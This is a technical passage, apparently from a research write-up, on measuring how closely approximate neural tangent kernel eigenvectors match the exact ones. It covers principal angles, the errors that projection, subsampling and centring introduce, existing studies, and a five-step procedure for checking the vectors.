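Principal angles measure how far apart two k-dimensional spaces are. Put the k exact eigenvectors, each of length 1, in the columns of V and the approximate ones in the columns of V̂. The singular values of VᵀV̂ are the cosines of the k principal angles. In the example, comparing the vectors one by one gives angles of 22.5 degrees, but both principal angles between the planes are zero. The angles also satisfy

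‖V̂V̂ᵀ − VVᵀ‖_F² = 2 Σ sin²θᵢ,

and, as *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) notes, this quantity doesn't depend on which perpendicular vectors represent each space.

Lin's scores for the addition networks are sums of cos²θᵢ. The MLP scored 26.53 out of 28 for the waves in a + b. It would get this score if all 28 angles were about 13 degrees, or if one wave were missing completely and the other 27 were off by less than 8 degrees. The largest angle should therefore be reported along with the sum.

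The sum should also be compared with the value expected by chance. In N dimensions, a random k-dimensional subspace and a fixed l-dimensional one have an average score of kl/N. For Lin's 56 eigenvectors, 28 waves and 841 inputs, this gives 1.86, close to the 1.80 that Lin measured for random vectors. With only 100 inputs, two unrelated 25-dimensional subspaces would score an average of 6.25 out of 25.

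The right comparison depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to compare | What the error must be small relative to |
|---|---|---|
| The network learns a pattern at a certain rate | Eigenvalues | The eigenvalue |
| A particular vector is an eigenvector of the exact kernel | Angle between the two vectors | The gap to the nearest other eigenvalue |
| The first k modes together contain certain patterns | Largest principal angle | The gap between eigenvalues k and k + 1 |
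| A pattern detects a feature on unseen inputs | Detection score on those inputs | No condition on the spectrum |

Sometimes a kernel determines only an eigenspace, not the individual eigenvectors within it. If the kernel is unchanged when the number a is shifted by the same amount in both inputs, the sine and cosine waves of the same frequency in a have equal eigenvalues. Any rotation of the pair is equally valid, so two exact computations could return different eigenvectors.

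### Effects of each approximation on the modes

**Merged outputs.** Merging outputs changes the kernel systematically. Summing the logits can remove modes, and the trace kernel can mix them. Suppose the eNTK has two modes with eigenvalue 1, perpendicular output patterns, and input patterns 60 degrees apart. The trace kernel then has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and its leading eigenvector lies halfway between the two input patterns, 30 degrees from each. Its two eigenvectors still span the same plane as the input patterns.

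The eigenvectors of a merged kernel have fewer entries than those of the eNTK, so one can't compare them directly. Instead, one can arrange an eNTK eigenvector as a matrix Q with one row per input and one column per output, and use the merged kernel's first k eigenvectors as the columns of U. Then ‖UᵀQ‖_F² is the share of the eNTK eigenvector that the merged kernel's eigenvectors can represent, whatever its pattern across outputs. A random U would give k/N on average, where N is the number of inputs.

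**Random projection.** Besides the noise floor of about tr(K)/k, projection mixes leading modes with one another. With a Gaussian projection, the term that links modes i and j is √(λᵢλⱼ) times the inner product of two random vectors, which has a standard deviation of about 1/√k. Dividing by the difference between the eigenvalues gives the typical angle in radians:

θ ≈ √(λᵢλⱼ/k)/(λᵢ − λⱼ).

| Second eigenvalue below the first by | Typical angle at k = 4,096 | k for a typical angle of 5.7° |
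|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3° | 200 |
| 10% | 8.5° | 9,000 |
| 1% | Almost complete mixing | 990,000 |

A projection to a few thousand dimensions can therefore preserve a well-separated eigenspace without preserving the individual eigenvectors in it. Mahowald and colleagues claim that a projection dimension proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs keeps the eigenvalues within a small relative error. This can't hold for all eigenvalues in general, because a kernel projected to k dimensions has at most k nonzero eigenvalues.

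**Subsampling.** If a scalar kernel's modes behave like independent normal variables across the inputs, the same formula applies with the number of inputs m in place of k. With 1,024 random inputs, two modes whose eigenvalues differ by 10% typically mix by about 17 degrees, even if the kernel is computed exactly on those inputs. A subset can also miss rare modes.

The choice of inputs also affects which eigenvectors lead. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that, in linear networks trained on clustered data, features of clusters with more samples have larger eigenvalues. The paper extends its findings empirically to a two-layer ReLU network and ResNet-18. As an example, suppose there are two groups of inputs, and every gradient has length 1. If gradients are identical within each group and perpendicular between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the group sizes. Groups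 of 900 and 100 each have a distinct eigenvector, but with 500 inputs in each group, the eigenvalues are equal and any mixture of the two groups' eigenvectors is also an eigenvector.

Lin used the same number of windows for each part of speech, although some are much more common than others in ordinary stories. Balancing the classes makes the rarer ones easier to test for, but the order of the modes may differ on natural text.

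**Unconverged Lanczos.** Too few steps leave later eigenvectors mixed with their neighbours, but unlike the errors from merging, this mixing disappears with more steps.

**Layerwise kernels.** One layer's modes differ from the whole network's, but they can be close if that layer dominates. Suppose a layer's kernel has leading eigenvalues 100 and 50, and the sum of the other layers' kernels has a largest eigenvalue of 1. By the Davis–Kahan bound, the network's first eigenvector is then within 2.3 degrees of the layer's. The layerwise kernels of Lin's Transformer differ by orders of magnitude, so the largest ones may approximate the full kernel's leading modes. The smaller kernels' modes may not appear among the network's leading modes.

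Reusing an old kernel after training the network further is also an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the eigenvalue gaps. *When can we Approximate Wide Contrastive Models with Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) bounds how much the representations from principal component analysis change between the start of training and a later time. The bound grows with training time, shrinks with network width, and has the eigenvalue gap after the last retained component in a denominator. It compares the representations only up to a rotation, so it too applies to the eigenspace and not to individual eigenvectors.

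### The near-constant top mode

The leading eigenvector is often almost the same for every input because the gradients share a common part. Write each gradient as gᵢ = ḡ + dᵢ, where ḡ is the mean over the inputs. Each kernel entry is then

Kᵢⱼ = ‖ḡ‖² + ḡ·dᵢ + ḡ·dⱼ + dᵢ·dⱼ.

The term ‖ḡ‖² is the same for every pair, so by itself it would give a kernel with one mode, a constant eigenvector with eigenvalue N‖ḡ‖². Even a small shared part makes this eigenvalue large. For 1,000 gradients of length 1, an average kernel entry of 0.1 gives an eigenvalue of 100, or a tenth of the trace. The rest of the trace may be spread over hundreds of modes. Jacot and colleagues attribute the almost constant first component of their MNIST kernel to not centring it.

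*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) adds a term αbbᵀ to a 100 by 100 diagonal matrix with one eigenvalue of 300, one of 150 and 98 smaller, equal ones. As α grows, the vector b aligns with higher-ranked eigenvectors. A growing mean gradient should move the constant pattern up the spectrum in the same way, and mix it with modes that have similar eigenvalues. The constant pattern among the top five eigenvectors of Lin's Transformer may be an example of this.

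Centring removes the constant mode. It replaces each gradient gᵢ with dᵢ, which turns the kernel into

K_c = HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/N

and 1 is a vector of ones. In practice, one subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean from the kernel and adds back the overall mean. For Lanczos, it is enough to subtract the mean from the vector before each kernel-vector product and from the result afterwards. For projected gradients, one subtracts their mean, which gives the same result as centring the full gradients first because projection is linear. If the kernel has several outputs per input, each output needs its own mean.

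If the constant vector is exactly an eigenvector, centring leaves all the other eigenvectors and their eigenvalues unchanged. Otherwise, it can change them considerably. For example, two inputs with perpendicular gradients of squared lengths 4 and 1 have the kernel diag(4, 1), and each of its eigenvectors is nonzero on only one input. After centring, the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (1, −1)/√2, which has eigenvalue 2.5 and lies at 45 degrees to both original eigenvectors. In general, the i-th eigenvalue of the centred kernel lies between the (i + 1)-th and i-th eigenvalues of the original.

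Whether to centre depends on the question. If the average output is wrong, the constant mode describes something that the network really does learn quickly, so an analysis of learning speed should keep it. Once the loss gradient g averages to zero over the inputs, the centred kernel determines how the outputs move relative to their mean:

HΔf ≈ −ηHKHg.

In a network with an output bias, training pushes g towards this state. Centring the kernel also makes it easier to find features that distinguish inputs, and to compare two kernels that might otherwise look alike only because they share a constant mode.

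Centring the target has a different effect from centring the kernel. *Learnable Spectral Activations* (2026) studies networks that represent a signal, such as an image, as a function of coordinates. It subtracts the mean from the target signal and measures how much of the result lies along the first m eigenvectors of the uncentred kernel. If the first eigenvector is nearly constant, it contributes almost nothing to this measure, because subtracting the mean removes the signal's constant component.

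Strong patterns in the data can produce other large modes that centring doesn't remove. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) tested a theory of kernel spectra on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using networks with five hidden layers of 10,000 units each. The neural tangent kernel's eigenvalues closely matched the theory only after the images' ten leading principal components were removed. The last-layer kernel's eigenvalues matched it whether or not those components were removed.

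### Comparisons on trained networks

No published study appears to measure the angles between the leading eigenvectors of a trained network's exact eNTK, or exact gradient Gram matrix, and those of a merged, projected or subsampled version. The closest studies either measure something else or have no exact kernel to compare against.

Mohamadi and colleagues used both the exact and the sum-of-logits kernel in their CIFAR-10 tests, before and after training, but compared only norms, extreme eigenvalues and regression predictions. Decomposing the same matrices, which have 10,000 rows, would also have given the eigenvectors.

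Engel and colleagues found that random projection lowered Kendall's τ only slightly on ResNet18 and BERT-base. But their kernel-based classifier learns its own weights for the kernel's columns, so it can undo much of the mixing between eigenvectors. The small drop therefore doesn't show that projection preserved the individual eigenvectors. Xu tested how projection affects singular values, but not singular vectors.

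Mahowald and colleagues compared eigenvectors after splitting their 500 distilled images into ten clusters, although their reference was not an exact kernel on real data. For one logit, it took 32 modes to cover 95% of the whole kernel's trace. Each cluster's eigenvectors lay almost entirely within the span of these 32 modes restricted to that cluster's images.

This near-perfect containment is less impressive than it sounds, because a cluster has only 50 images on average. In 50 dimensions, a random 32-dimensional space would contain 64% of any vector's squared length by chance. The clusters' modes missed roughly 14% of the whole kernel's variation, which is stronger evidence that the two sets of modes differ. The test couldn't detect errors from distilling the images or projecting the gradients, because the reference kernel already used both steps.

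Training may make the leading eigenspace easier to preserve. In a trained network, *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* found large eigenvalues separated from the rest in both the last-layer kernel and the neural tangent kernel. The first two eigenvectors of the last-layer kernel accounted for 96% of the variance in the training labels. A wider gap between the leading eigenvalues and the rest would make the leading eigenspace less sensitive to approximation errors, but the individual eigenvectors could still be sensitive if the gaps within the leading group are small. The labels in this experiment came from a simple formula, so the gaps may be different on real tasks.

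Lin's MLP for modular addition would be a good first test for filling this gap in the evidence. Its full eNTK, with 841 inputs and 29 outputs, takes only 2.4 gigabytes, and we know which patterns it should contain. One could apply each approximation to this kernel and measure how far the score falls from 26.53.

### A procedure for checking approximate eigenvectors

A researcher who wants to rely on approximate eigenvectors can check them in five steps:

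1. **Compute an exact kernel on a small subset.** For a classifier with ten outputs, 1,000 inputs are feasible. For Gemma-3-270M, the reduced kernel on 32 passages has 20,480 rows and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Computing it from kernel-vector products would take about 45 minutes at the speed assumed for Lin's experiment.
2. **Measure the angles.** Apply the approximation to the same inputs, with the same centring. Compare the eigenvalues, the individual vectors and the principal angles for several numbers of modes, and report the gaps and the chance level too. With only 32 passages, 25 modes of a merged kernel would cover 78% of a random pattern, so it is better to compare about five.
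3. **Repeat with new random seeds.** Keep the network and inputs fixed, but change the projection, the landmarks or the Lanczos starting vector.
4. **Increase the budget.** Double the projection dimension k, the number of landmarks or the number of Lanczos steps until the angles that matter for the claim stop changing.
5. **Compute residuals on the full dataset.** Multiply the exact kernel by each approximate eigenvector, which takes one kernel-vector product per vector.

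Comparing runs with different random seeds gives an estimate of the random error even when the exact kernel is too large to compute. If two runs have independent random errors and each gives an eigenvector at a small angle θ from the true one, the angle between the two is about √2 θ, so dividing the measured angle by √2 estimates θ. This comparison can't detect systematic errors, such as the modes that the sum-of-logits kernel loses with every seed.

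When the projection dimension doubles, the random mixing should shrink by a factor of about √2. If the individual vectors keep changing while the principal angles stay small, the eigenspace is reliable but the eigenvalue gaps within it are too small to separate the vectors. Drawing new inputs is a separate test that also shows how much the patterns depend on the sample. One can compare two samples by extending both sets of eigenvectors to a common set of new inputs and measuring the principal angles there.

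The error in an approximate eigenvector depends on the size of the residual relative to the eigenvalue gap, not relative to the eigenvalue. In the example with eigenvalues 10, 9 and 1, the approximate leading vector v gives vᵀKv = 9.85 and a residual of 0.35. This residual is less than 4% of the eigenvalue but 41% of the distance from 9.85 to the next eigenvalue, 9. The sine of the angle between v and the exact leading eigenvector is 0.38, close to the 41%.

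The same kernel-vector products can also be used to correct the approximate eigenvectors. If these are the columns of V̂, multiplying V̂ by the eigenvectors of the small matrix V̂ᵀKV̂ gives the best approximations to the eigenvectors of K within their span. In the example, the two approximate eigenvectors span the correct plane, so this step recovers both exact eigenvectors. For 25 eigenvectors, it takes 25 kernel-vector products and a 25 by 25 eigenproblem.

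Small residuals don't rule out a missing mode. To check for one, we can multiply a random vector by K several times, removing its components along V̂ after each product, and normalize the result to a unit vector w. If wᵀKw is larger than the smallest eigenvalue of V̂ᵀKV̂, the approximation has missed part of the leading eigenspace.
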